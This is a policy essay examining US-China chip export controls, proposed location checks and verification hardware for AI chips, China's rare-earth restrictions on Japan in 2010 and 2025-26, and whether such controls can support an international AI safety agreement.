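China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, eleven weeks after the House bill appeared and just over two weeks after the United States promised to allow H20 sales again. According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, shut-off switches or spyware.

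No public evidence shows that Nvidia's H20 chip had location tracking or a shut-off switch. Nvidia's chips could already prove their identity, but tracking them would also require new software and landmarks, which are servers at known locations. A location check doesn't require a shut-off switch, and an early version of the Chip Security Act said the government could not require one, according to the CAIS Action Fund.

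The Chinese suspicion had some basis in American proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) mentions a licensing system that could disable undeclared AI servers. Under such a system, a chip stops working unless it periodically receives a new permit. Researchers suggested this for enforcing agreements, but a Chinese company that runs its business on Nvidia chips would have good reason to fear that the US government might use it in a trade dispute.

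Chinese orders for the H20 stayed very small. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that the company had sold about $50 million worth in the previous quarter. She blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China. The security allegations probably discouraged some buyers, but their effect is hard to separate from Beijing's wider effort to make companies use Chinese processors. The allegations also gave Beijing a security reason for that effort, which helped Huawei.

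### What an agreement on training would need

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size without telling each other, each would want to know whether the other had large undeclared chip clusters and what its declared clusters were doing.

Location checks help detect undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If a government had hidden 1% of a million chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of the 10,000 hidden chips. The owner would then have to explain why it could not present that chip.

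This only works if the register lists every relevant chip. American export records don't include Huawei's processors, so China would have to open its own factories' records, and the United States would have to do the same for chips that never leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors once concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Two governments checking only registered chips could likewise miss unregistered ones.

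Verifiers need other tools to find out what a declared cluster is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest putting devices on the network cables to record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Verifiers could compare the sample with the work the owner declared. They could also test whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires by running them on separate, secure chips. A more ambitious idea is to lock a whole server inside a tamper-proof case that allows only permitted work.

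*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that could check its distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area. A government could then show that it was keeping an agreement without revealing to its rival where its data centres were. Location might matter less if such devices worked reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could trust a tamper-proof device to enforce the rules wherever it was.

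### A device imposed by one side

Under the American approach, Nvidia writes the chip's software, creates its keys and runs the landmark servers, and BIS can ask to see the results. This is enough to catch a reseller who has moved chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen. But a Chinese data centre would have to trust that the software only checked location and that a future US government wouldn't order Nvidia to change it, a risk it could lower by buying from Huawei.

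Both governments would have to trust any device used to verify an agreement. With a recorder on a network cable, for example, Chinese engineers would worry that it could leak a model's design, and American engineers would worry that the data centre's owner could feed it false data. To address both worries, the manufacturer could publish the recorder's design and let each side take apart randomly chosen units before the rest were installed. Each side would need its own seals and keys, so that neither could change the device alone. The same equipment would also have to go into American data centres.

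This would take longer to build than a location check, and the rivals would have to agree on details that reveal how their best AI systems work. It also could not replace the American approach for catching smugglers, who don't consent to inspection. But the location check and the recorder need some of the same parts, including keys that an owner can't extract and reliable records of who has which chip.

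### Whether enforcement spoils the tool

The argument against using location checks to enforce export controls is that China will come to see every such device as an American weapon. China had already summoned Nvidia when the Chip Security Act was only a proposal. If the United States now uses the checks to find and punish Chinese buyers, Chinese officials who later favour a shared system will have to defend something that resembles them. CSIS also warns that such requirements could reduce trust in American chips. If buyers switch to Huawei, an American register could not cover their new chips. A feature found only in exported chips could also add to the Chinese competition authority's case that Nvidia discriminates against Chinese customers.

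Avellar and Grunewald take the opposite view, arguing that export enforcement lets governments test tools for later AI agreements while getting some immediate benefit. There is no such agreement yet, so nobody is buying equipment to verify one. But Congress cares about smuggling, and its pressure led Nvidia to build tracking software it might not otherwise have built. Smugglers will try to defeat the checks, and their attempts will expose weaknesses that a laboratory test could miss.

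That argument is convincing for location checks, but less so for the equipment an agreement would need most. Timed replies cost a few million dollars a year, which a charity or a small government programme could afford without help from export enforcement. The network recorders and tamper-proof servers are much harder to develop, and BIS doesn't need them to tell whether a chip has left Malaysia. Enforcement might pay for better protection of the keys, because smugglers would have a reason to attack them, but it gives Nvidia no reason to let Chinese engineers inspect the result.

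The objection applies more to the American product than to the method. Chinese engineers can check how fast light travels through fibre, and they could run their own landmarks. They are unlikely to accept Nvidia's software and keys under any agreement, whether or not BIS has used these tools against smugglers. Enforcement would do more lasting harm, politically, if it led Beijing to reject all foreign equipment in its data centres. Washington could reduce that risk by publishing the software, limiting reports to whether a chip is in a permitted country, and prohibiting remote shut-off by law. It could also apply the same check to chips in American data centres, which the Chip Security Act would not cover because it is a law on exports.

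## How fast buyers can replace Chinese supply: Japan since 2010

China will have leverage over minerals until its customers can buy elsewhere, just as the United States will have leverage over advanced chips until China can make its own. Japan has spent sixteen years trying to depend less on Chinese rare earths. Since late 2025 China has again withheld some of them, which has tested Japan's progress.

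### The cut-off of 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, called the Senkaku in Japan and the Diaoyu in China. Japan arrested the captain. China suspended high-level contacts, and Japanese traders soon reported that their rare earths had stopped arriving. Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China’s rare-earth policy* (2010), summarising a New York Times report from mid-October, said that Hitachi, Sony and others had received no rare earths for three weeks.

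China denied that there was an embargo, and Japan found it hard to complain to the World Trade Organization because China had published no measure. Some scholars also doubt that an embargo took place. Iain Johnston, a political scientist, found no obvious pattern in Japan's customs records, although an order from Beijing should have reduced arrivals of every rare earth at every port. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, who studied the episode in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, think China did try to stop the trade. They note that volumes were so small that one ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could meet a good part of Japan's normal demand. A reporter for the Japanese business daily Nikkei told them that Beijing had clearly given an order, and that it was no surprise if customs houses had carried it out differently.

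Japan released the captain on 24 September. Gholz and Hughes write that China ended the embargo when he returned, but companies were still waiting for shipments in October. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) puts the stoppage at nearly two months. Chinese exporters had almost used up their export quota for the year, which may explain part of the delay.

### What Japan did about it

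The Japanese government assembled a package of just over $1 billion, according to The New York Times' *How Japan Built a Rare-Earth Supply Chain Without China*. Some of the money helped Japanese companies find other suppliers. The trading house Sojitz and JOGMEC, the government body for mineral security, invested in Lynas, an Australian mining company that was struggling financially. Lynas was building a refinery in Malaysia, where local opposition and lawsuits delayed its opening by months. A Sojitz manager told the newspaper that the cost gap with Chinese refineries was "absolutely unbridgeable" without public support.

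Manufacturers also learned to use smaller amounts of rare earths. Magnet makers had mixed dysprosium through the whole magnet, but began concentrating it near the surface. Recycling grew too, though it suits tungsten better than rare earths because each product contains so little rare earth material. Demand for yttrium fell partly because LEDs replaced fluorescent lamps, which would have happened without any embargo.

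Private stocks grew during the crisis instead of shrinking. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had kept a year's supply of magnet grinding waste to recycle if prices rose. According to Gholz and Hughes, its customers asked it to leave that supply alone and build up a second year's worth. This was sensible for each customer, but such hoarding makes a shortage worse for everyone else.

China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020, according to Solís and Tagami in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?* CSIS's *Beyond Aid and Trade* gives 93% for 2009 and 66% for 2025. The two series evidently count different things, so comparing 58% in 2020 with 66% in 2025 does not prove that dependence has risen again. Both show a fall of 27 percentage points. In the first series, the fall took eleven years, or about 2.5 points a year,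 with a willing government and a large magnet industry to supply.

Some of the fall may also have come from magnet makers leaving Japan. Rhodium Group argues that Japan's effort seems to have sped up their move to countries where they could freely use Chinese materials. If a magnet maker moves abroad, Japan imports less Chinese rare earth but more magnets, so its supply is no more secure.

### Why the pressure failed in 2010

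Gholz and Hughes found that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the damage, even though China dominated production and Japan seemed to have no alternative. They chose the episode because those conditions made it look like an ideal case for economic sanctions. They argue that the harm a sanction does depends on how much of the supply the sanctioning country controls, the target's share of demand, and how easily the target can change what it uses. If there are many other buyers, they can resell to the target or leave other producers' output for it to buy, as happened with oil after the Arab embargo of 1973.

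For the concentration of supply they suggest the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's share:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A concentration index that sums the squares of suppliers' shares is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten equal suppliers. If each country counts as one supplier, China's 58% share of Japan's rare earth imports in 2020 contributes 0.34 to the index. But Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* reports that China refines over 99% of heavy rare earths, which puts the index for refining them above 0.98. An average across all rare earths therefore doesn't show that some elements have almost no other supplier.

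This is the main reason to doubt that the lesson of 2010 still holds for dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Eiki Tagami, a researcher in Tokyo interviewed in Solís and Tagami's Brookings article, adds that deposits of some of these elements are found in few places, and that refining them without harming workers or the environment is expensive. Japan found a second source of neodymium, a light rare earth, in Australian and American mines much more easily than a second source of dysprosium.

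China's methods have also improved since 2010, when smuggling and private stockpiles reduced the effect of its restrictions. MOFCOM now collects information from licence applications that makes smuggling and stockpiling harder. Gerard DiPippo of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Trivium China's podcast that Beijing can therefore increase the pressure quickly.

Gholz and Hughes concede that the embargo may have failed because China was not fully committed to it. They had no evidence from inside the Chinese government. If China's commitment was weak, Japan's success shows little about how buyers would cope with an embargo that China was determined to enforce.

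The market's response also did some lasting harm to suppliers outside China. High prices after 2010 led companies to open new mines and manufacturers to use less rare-earth material. Prices then fell, and demand for some rare earths never recovered. The company that owned Mountain Pass, the only large American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015, and Lynas needed further help from its Japanese backers.

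### What China has withheld since late 2025

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan. China last exported dysprosium or terbium metal to Japan in October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

On 6 January 2026, MOFCOM formally banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, and for any other use that could strengthen Japan's military. A ministry spokesperson openly linked the ban to Takaichi's remarks, making the ministry more open about its reasons than it had been in earlier disputes with the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan's Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026) cites an estimate that the ban could affect 40% of Chinese exports to Japan. Hours after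 announcing the ban, China opened an anti-dumping case on a Japanese chipmaking material.

In February, MOFCOM barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. Thomson Reuters explains that the usual time limit on licence decisions does not apply to those on the watch list, so MOFCOM can take as long as it likes. A company waiting for dysprosium could therefore run out without ever being refused a licence.

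Civilian trade can officially continue, but Chinese exports to Japan of the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025 fell 51% in the first half of 2026, compared with a 16% fall in exports to the world as a whole, according to the Chinese state news site Huanqiu, which cites Japanese press analysis of customs data. The gap is good evidence that Chinese officials were singling out Japan. By June, Japan had received no shipments of some intermediate forms of tungsten from China that year, and yttrium exports had almost stopped. China continued to export light rare earths, which are not under export controls, to Japan.

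A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described these measures as less severe than those of 2010 and apparently calibrated to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. China also kept selling Japan finished magnets, though fewer than before. Yoshikiyo Shimamine, an economist quoted by Huanqiu, suspects this is deliberate. If Japanese firms can get Chinese magnets but not the dysprosium to make their own, their customers will gradually switch to Chinese suppliers.

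### How well the preparations held

Japan's stocks gave it time, and there was no wave of factory closures in the first half of 2026 like that of spring 2025, though companies were using up inventories and looking for other suppliers. Sugiyama and Suzuki of Reuters found that nearly 200 company filings in May and June mentioned rare earths. In more than two-thirds of these, the company said export controls were hurting its business or might do so. Yuriy Humber, a consultant in Tokyo, told Creamer Media (2026) at about that time that a full year of restrictions would cause big problems.

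Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium-iron alloy in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the first half of 2024. But that figure excludes dysprosium oxide, which Lynas has produced in Malaysia since May 2025. Magnet makers also need less dysprosium per magnet than they did in 2010, so Japan's preparations have probably helped most with dysprosium.

They helped much less with yttrium. Japan imported 294 tonnes of yttrium oxide from January to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. China was sending almost none by then, so most of it probably came through other countries. The price in Europe passed $1,000 a kilogram in September, more than a hundred times the price in China, according to Argus figures quoted by Huanqiu. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) reports that in October Japanese officials and traders warned that shortages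 could disrupt the car, defence and chip industries within months. Tokyo asked the US government and large American companies to help persuade Beijing to relax its controls.

Japan had thus reached the limits of its preparations for yttrium about a year after supplies dried up. The warning may be exaggerated, since its purpose was to obtain American help. But yttrium protects the inside of etching machines, and Japan makes many of the world's chipmaking tools. A dispute about Taiwan could plausibly interrupt the supply of equipment to chip factories elsewhere.

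Planners also have trouble knowing what to stockpile for the chip industry. Carmakers know where they use magnets, but Tagami points out that chipmakers keep their processes secret and that few people understand both the processes and the minerals well enough to say which missing element would stop a factory.

The Japanese government is now selling minerals from its reserves and spending heavily on new supply. The sales brought in ¥12.2 billion in the 2025 financial year, more than four times as much as in 2010, although higher prices explain a large part of the increase. JOGMEC won't disclose what it sold. The trade ministry has requested ¥529 billion, about $3 billion, for mineral reserves and mines in the 2027 financial year. Toru Okabe, a rare-earth specialist at the University of Tokyo, thinks Japan should hold at least ten years' supply, bought when prices are low.

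### New supply, built and promised

Most of the new production in the United States and allied countries is either in light rare earths or still on paper.

| Producer | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, United States | Neodymium and praseodymium, gadolinium, some magnets | Dysprosium and terbium; capacity for 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, starting in 2028 |
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | Light rare earths; dysprosium and terbium since 2025 | New mines in South-East Asia with Sojitz |
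| Shin-Etsu and Proterial, Japan | Shin-Etsu refines 16 rare earths at two sites | A new refinery each, with the state paying at least half |
| Alcoa and Sojitz, Western Australia | | About 100 tonnes of gallium a year from an alumina refinery |
| Korea Zinc, South Korea | | About 10 tonnes of germanium a year from a zinc smelter, starting in 2028 |
| Seabed near Minamitorishima, Japan | Trial extraction from a depth of 6,000 metres, February 2026 | Industrial-scale trial in 2027 |

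MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, has the strongest government support. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a stake in the company and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. If the market price is $60, the government pays the company the other $50. The company can therefore survive the kind of price fall that ruined its predecessor.

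In July 2025, the United States was importing magnets directly from China at a rate of about 7,400 tonnes a year. MP's planned output could in principle replace these, but not the magnets that arrive inside foreign motors and cars. High-temperature magnets will also depend on the company's dysprosium and terbium, which it was still preparing to produce in October, according to *Japan is Just "Months" Away From Running Out of a Critical Rare* (Bleeker, 2026), an article on an investment site. The company has announced no revenue from yttrium, and the United States imported no yttrium oxide in May or June 2026.

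The gallium and germanium projects are much smaller than the shortfalls S&P Global forecast for the end of 2026. The Australian plant's 100 tonnes would cover about 15% of the 678-tonne gap in gallium, and Korea Zinc's 10 tonnes about 6% of the 177-tonne gap in germanium. Chipmakers would also need someone to turn the metal into wafers. Cory Combs of Trivium China said Australia was already recovering some gallium, but knew of no large producer outside China that makes the gallium nitride base on which manufacturers build power chips.

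Governments disagree about how to pay for this. Japan wants the G7 countries to agree on minimum prices (Asia Times, 2026), and Washington has proposed a price floor backed by tariffs. Rhodium Group objects that tariffs on minerals would raise costs for magnet and car makers in the G7, whose customers would then buy Chinese magnets and cars. This objection is sound for tariffs but does not apply in the same way to MP's guarantee, under which customers still pay the market price and taxpayers make up the difference. For heavy rare earths, Tagami would go further and have governments promise to buy a new refinery's entire output for a fixed period, because the market is very small and Chinese producers could easily depress prices.

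In June the G7 also pledged to cut reliance on any single country for rare earths to 60% or less by 2030. Japan is already close to that figure. It could meet the target by importing more Australian neodymium and still have no secure source of yttrium.

### How fast China is replacing American technology

China began with a much larger import bill. It imported $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, according to *Countering China's weaponisation of its manufacturing dominance*, a post on the economics blog Urbanomics. Combs put the value of China's whole rare-earth industry at only $1 billion to $2 billion. China's worst dependence is on foreign chipmaking tools and materials. The blog reports that China could make only about 5% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries the circuit pattern onto the wafer, that it needed for one older type of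 chip. Japan dominates photoresist production. These estimates date from 2022 to 2024, so China has probably improved on them.

The hardest tool to replace is ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which the company has never sold to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would take longer still, since ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Reuters also reported that month that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

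China can reduce its dependence on Nvidia without matching ASML. Huawei already makes AI processors with older lithography machines, at greater cost and in smaller numbers, and Beijing has been holding back imports of the H200 to give Chinese processors a market. Production volume is the important factor, because in Rhodium Group's model, fast growth in Chinese chip production would erase most of what strict American enforcement could gain by 2030.

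DiPippo expects China to have strong mineral leverage for at least five more years, which he calls a conservative estimate. Leverage over both minerals and chips may therefore last until about 2030 or beyond, though both estimates are very uncertain. The technology for refining heavy rare earths exists outside China, and Tagami blames the shortage on poor policy design more than on a lack of money or skill, so governments willing to cover losses for a decade could shorten the wait for minerals. More money would probably help China less with chips, because it has spent heavily on them for years and still lacks some of the most precise machines.

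A government could build refineries for dysprosium and yttrium by 2030 and find that its factories had meanwhile come to rely on other Chinese goods, such as batteries or industrial chemicals. DiPippo and a colleague found about 300 categories of intermediate goods in which China has more than half of world exports by both value and volume, and the number has grown quickly since 2022. Restricting most of these goods would cost China more than restricting rare earths, because its companies earn far more from selling them.

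## What the cases show about using chip controls for AI safety

The table compares the seven cases, including the American measures and the pressure on Japan.

| Case | Trigger | Who was hit | Time until it hurt | What was exchanged | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, 2023–24 | Dutch and US limits on chipmaking tools; US chip package of December 2024 | Makers of compound semiconductors and infrared optics outside China | Four months from the ban to acute US shortages | China suspended the ban as part of the truce | Licences permanent; ban on US civilian buyers suspended until 27 January 2027 |
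| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | US tariffs | Carmakers in the US, Europe and Japan | Under two months | Faster licences for chip-design software and probably the H20 | Licences permanent; US restrictions withdrawn |
| Rule on goods made abroad, October 2025 | US Affiliates Rule | Nobody yet, as the main clauses never applied | – | One suspension for another | Both rules suspended until 10 January 2027 |
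| Cases against US chip companies, 2023–25 | Mostly US chip controls and company listings | Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm and others | Under two months for Micron; no penalty yet for Nvidia | Chinese promise to end its investigations | Micron ban in force; Nvidia case open |
| US chip controls during the truce, 2026 | Nvidia's lobbying; Chinese use of rented chips | Chinese companies that rent chips abroad | Up to 90 days | Nothing announced | H200 licences and remote-access rule in force |
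| Location checks, 2025–26 | US bill on tracking chips | Nvidia's sales in China | Within months | Nothing | Bill before Congress; Nvidia requires its own software |
| Japan, 2010 and 2026 | Arrest of a Chinese captain; remarks on Taiwan | Japanese manufacturers | Weeks in 2010; about a year for yttrium | Captain's release in 2010; nothing since | 2010 stoppage over; new restrictions in force |

Every export control that the United States or China gave up or suspended in an exchange was less than a year old. The H20 ban had lasted three months, the Affiliates Rule six weeks and China's gallium ban eleven months. The American chip controls of 2022 and China's gallium licences of 2023 stayed in place. Either government may have introduced some of the newer measures to trade them away. Older controls may also be harder to drop, because companies have adapted to them and officials are used to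 defending them. If either explanation is right, a new safety rule would be most at risk in its first year.

China gave up bans but kept its licensing systems, which it can tighten or loosen without announcing anything. *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that licensing lets Beijing adjust the flow of rare earths without committing to an irreversible cut-off.

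The United States would not secure its mineral supply by abandoning its chip controls, because tariffs and Taiwan set off some of the disputes. But even guidance on chips can put that supply at risk. On 13 May 2025, the day after the Geneva statement, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would break US export rules. The trade-law professor Cui Fan lists this warning as the first new American measure after Geneva. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely. Customs figures show that exports fell steeply but did not stop, though the guidance may well have slowed approvals.

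The carmakers that suffered first in 2025 have no particular stake in AI safety, so they had no reason to defend a chip rule that stood in the way of a settlement.

These patterns support an argument that chip controls are too unstable a basis for AI safety, because governments trade the controls for unrelated goods, a mineral cut-off could halt chip production, the truce runs for months while safety work needs years, and each country is trying to end its dependence on the other.

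### Controls as something to trade

Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco say in their CSIS paper that the United States used to change export controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. They argue that rivals and allies have reason to doubt the purpose of the remaining controls now that Washington has traded away some it once called non-negotiable. An ally that joins a new control also risks being left with it after Washington reverses course. The clearest example of such a reversal is the Affiliates Rule, and The Wire China (2025) wrote that China's rare-earth restrictions had forced that reversal.

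Cui agrees about the history but welcomes the change. He thinks the London talks of June 2025 were probably the first time Washington had responded in negotiations to Beijing's concerns about US export controls. In his view, this made the relationship more equal.

Just Security, an American law and policy journal, recommended that US officials state which security controls are not negotiable. Officials had already tried something similar when Bessent told senators in June 2025 that there was no trade of chips for rare earths, but a month later Lutnick described one. Such a statement needs to carry consequences for breaking it.

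Defenders of the controls can reply that Washington has never traded away the most important ones. It has kept the restrictions on advanced chipmaking tools through every round of talks since October 2022. ASML still can't sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, and BIS still refuses by default to license chips more powerful than the H200. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also weakens the CSIS researchers' claim, made earlier that year, that the United States had paused all export-control actions affecting China since Busan.

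This reply is right about trades, but the United States also loosened an older limit when it allowed exports of the H200, probably because of Nvidia's lobbying. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains. Keeping a safety rule out of trade talks would not be enough if a company could still get it loosened by lobbying.

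Forecasts differ on how long the pressure will last. Triolo expects China's rare-earth licensing to constrain American action for at least a decade. Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that the semiconductor controls will outlast China's rare-earth leverage. The November rule suggests that the constraint is narrower than Triolo implies, at least while China wants to keep the truce.

### A mineral cut-off and chip production

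Chip factories have kept running through every restriction so far, although Japan's yttrium shortage may change that. In the first two months of the 2026 restrictions, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell 43% and rare-earth shipments 78%, according to CSIS. Koren and her colleagues expect American supply chains to suffer if this continues, because Japan processes Chinese rare earths and specialty metals for US industry.

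A shortage of rare earths, gallium or germanium would not directly undo a safety rule, because chips already in data centres would keep working, and so would any checks on them. If factories made fewer new chips, the largest training runs would also grow more slowly. But Chinese factories would keep their supplies, so Huawei would probably gain customers, and a larger share of the world's new chips would not appear in any American register.

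The political effect is more dangerous, because one industry's vulnerability to supply cuts, such as carmaking's, can give China leverage over a government's chip policy. Stockpiles don't replace Chinese supply, but they let a government hold out longer against China's demands.

### Two-month renewals

Safety measures such as a shared register of chips would take years to build and be useful only if they lasted. But the truce now has to be renewed by 10 January, and AsiaOne reports that an extension will probably wait for the G20 meeting in Miami this month.

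Suppose that each renewal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened at the previous ones, and that an arrangement needs *n* renewals in a row. Its chance of surviving is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

If each renewal has a 95% chance of succeeding, an arrangement that must be renewed every two months has a 21% chance of lasting five years (thirty renewals, 0.95³⁰), while one renewed yearly has a 77% chance (five renewals, 0.95⁵).

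The comparison assumes that a two-month renewal has the same odds of success as a yearly one, which is probably wrong. A dispute has less time to arise in two months than in a year, so each two-month renewal should be more likely to succeed. If the risk depended only on how much time passed, a 95% chance per year would correspond to about 99.1% per two months, and both arrangements would have a 77% chance of lasting five years.

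Short renewals are worse only if the deadlines themselves create risk, for example by giving each government another occasion to demand more. That seems plausible. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told AsiaOne that China has learned to carry out its promises step by step. The odds of renewal will also change with events. A crisis over Taiwan could endanger several renewals in a row, and the next five years include an American presidential election. The two governments have renewed the suspensions of autumn 2025 only once, which is too few times to usefully estimate *p*.

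The calculation applies to the truce. If the truce lapsed, American chip controls could remain in place and would even become stricter, but the two governments would lose the calmer relations in which they might agree on joint safety measures.

Some export controls have lasted for decades. *Hard Then, Harder Now* examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. It operated from 1949 to 1994 without a treaty. But its members faced a common military threat, and today's allies have more to lose from restricting trade with China. The same study notes that the 2018 law behind the current US controls has no expiry date. That law lets the president impose controls but also leaves the president largely free to relax them.

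Congress could make particular controls firmer by writing them into law. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why in an essay on negotiation. If a government is free to concede, its partners may hold out because they believe it would rather do so than end the talks. But if a law fixes the government's position and the legislature clearly won't change that law in time, the partners can see that the government is unable to concede. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bind a president in this way on chips more powerful than the H200.

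Schelling also warned that two committed parties can end up in a stalemate. A fixed rule may become outdated too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, takes three years on average to agree on a new or revised control, according to CSIS, but BIS had to revise its first chip limits after one year. Congress could require a location check by law and let BIS set the technical details. BIS might then weaken those details under pressure, but it would find it harder to abandon the check.

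### How each country escapes

A control can keep affecting a rival's plans after it ends. When the United States restricted chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing redirected funding to Chinese suppliers, and CSIS reports that the urgency continued after the restrictions ended. American companies also lose business under controls. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology firms in March 2026, 56% said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays.

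China is also making it harder for the US to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. On 22 June 2026 it put the US companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export-control blacklist, according to *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. The two companies had received the most federal investment in rare-earth independence, $550 million and $1.6 billion respectively. The listings show that the truce does not stop China from adding restrictions. Both governments still extended their main suspensions in November, so FDD's conclusion that the pause in the minerals conflict was over was premature.

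The Soviet Union evaded CoCom export controls through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that it still fell behind because its economy could not spread and commercialise the technology, and that China does this much better. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

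Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can improve AI with better algorithms as well as better chips, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any fixed limit on computing power therefore becomes weaker over time, because developers need less of it each year to build a model of a given ability. A developer with more chips can still use the same methods to build a more capable model. The think tank proposes combining limits on the computing power used for training with restrictions on who may run models at scale and checks on who rents computing through the cloud. Developers would find it harder to evade all three, but someone with authority over the data centres would still have to enforce them.

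China will probably depend on foreign chipmaking tools, and the United States on Chinese minerals, until about 2030 or later. Supporters of controls can argue that controls could slow Chinese developers during those years. This would help AI safety only if governments use the time to build something that can outlast the controls, such as working inspections.

### Hostages and economic coercion

Dependence on a rival can also help sustain an agreement. In ancient times, enemies exchanged hostages to guarantee good behaviour, a practice Thomas Schelling considered a forerunner of modern deterrence. A side that has given a hostage has more to lose by cheating, and giving one voluntarily also signals that it intends to keep the agreement.

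*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes credible commitments, in which both parties act to protect their relationship, from credible threats, in which one party acts alone to gain an advantage. By this definition, the chip and mineral controls have mostly been threats. Each government has restricted the other's access to something it needs, but neither has offered anything as a guarantee.

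A simple model of coercion shows what would have to change. Suppose the two governments agree to limit AI training, and one could gain *g* by cheating. The other would detect this with probability *d* and respond by withholding goods worth *h* to the cheater. Cheating does not pay if

*d* × *h* > *g*

Suppose cheating is worth 10 and getting caught means losing goods worth 40. A 50% chance of detection makes the expected loss 20, which is enough to deter cheating, but a 20% chance makes it only 8, which is too little. The threat of withholding magnets or chips could therefore back up an inspection system but could not replace one.

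Other quarrels weaken the hostage. Let *q* be the probability that the supplier cuts off the goods anyway, because of tariffs or Taiwan. A government that expects this has less to lose by cheating, and the condition becomes

(1 − *q*) × *d* × *h* > *g*

With a 50% chance of detection, a 60% chance of an unrelated cut-off reduces the expected loss from cheating from 20 to 8. Cheating becomes worthwhile again, even though the inspections are as good as before. So if China also withholds magnets to punish remarks about Taiwan, the threat of withholding them becomes much less useful as a guarantee for an AI agreement.

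The threat must also be credible. A government that cuts off exports harms its own companies, so its rival may doubt that it would follow through. China's threat is fairly credible because its rare-earth industry is so small. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on credible commitments show that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out doesn't hurt the target more than the side that made it.

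American chips may give the United States less leverage over China than they did in early 2025. Cui thinks that in July and August of that year Beijing stopped hoping for looser chip controls and became more concerned with chip security and its own chipmakers. Beijing has since left H200s in warehouses. The United States can't deter China much by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing doesn't want its companies to buy. Threatening to withhold chipmaking tools would work better, because China still needs them.

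### What belongs in the same negotiation

Schelling's essay also suggests how to protect an AI agreement from trade disputes. He argued that an extortionate threat often works only if someone can attach it to an ordinary negotiation, and that protection against it "depends on refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". AI negotiators with no authority over tariffs or farm goods would have this protection. Bessent currently handles both AI and trade with China, so the two are not well separated.

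Keeping every issue separate would rule out some useful deals. Schelling imagines two projects that each cost 3 and are each worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other. If the parties discuss them separately, the second party has to pay for both, but if it can make one project depend on the other, it can get the first party to carry out one of them. Inspections and chip sales may be similar. China might see little benefit in admitting inspectors, and the United States little in selling better chips, but both might accept the two together. It would make sense to link matters that affect AI computing and to keep soybeans and Taiwan out of the talks.

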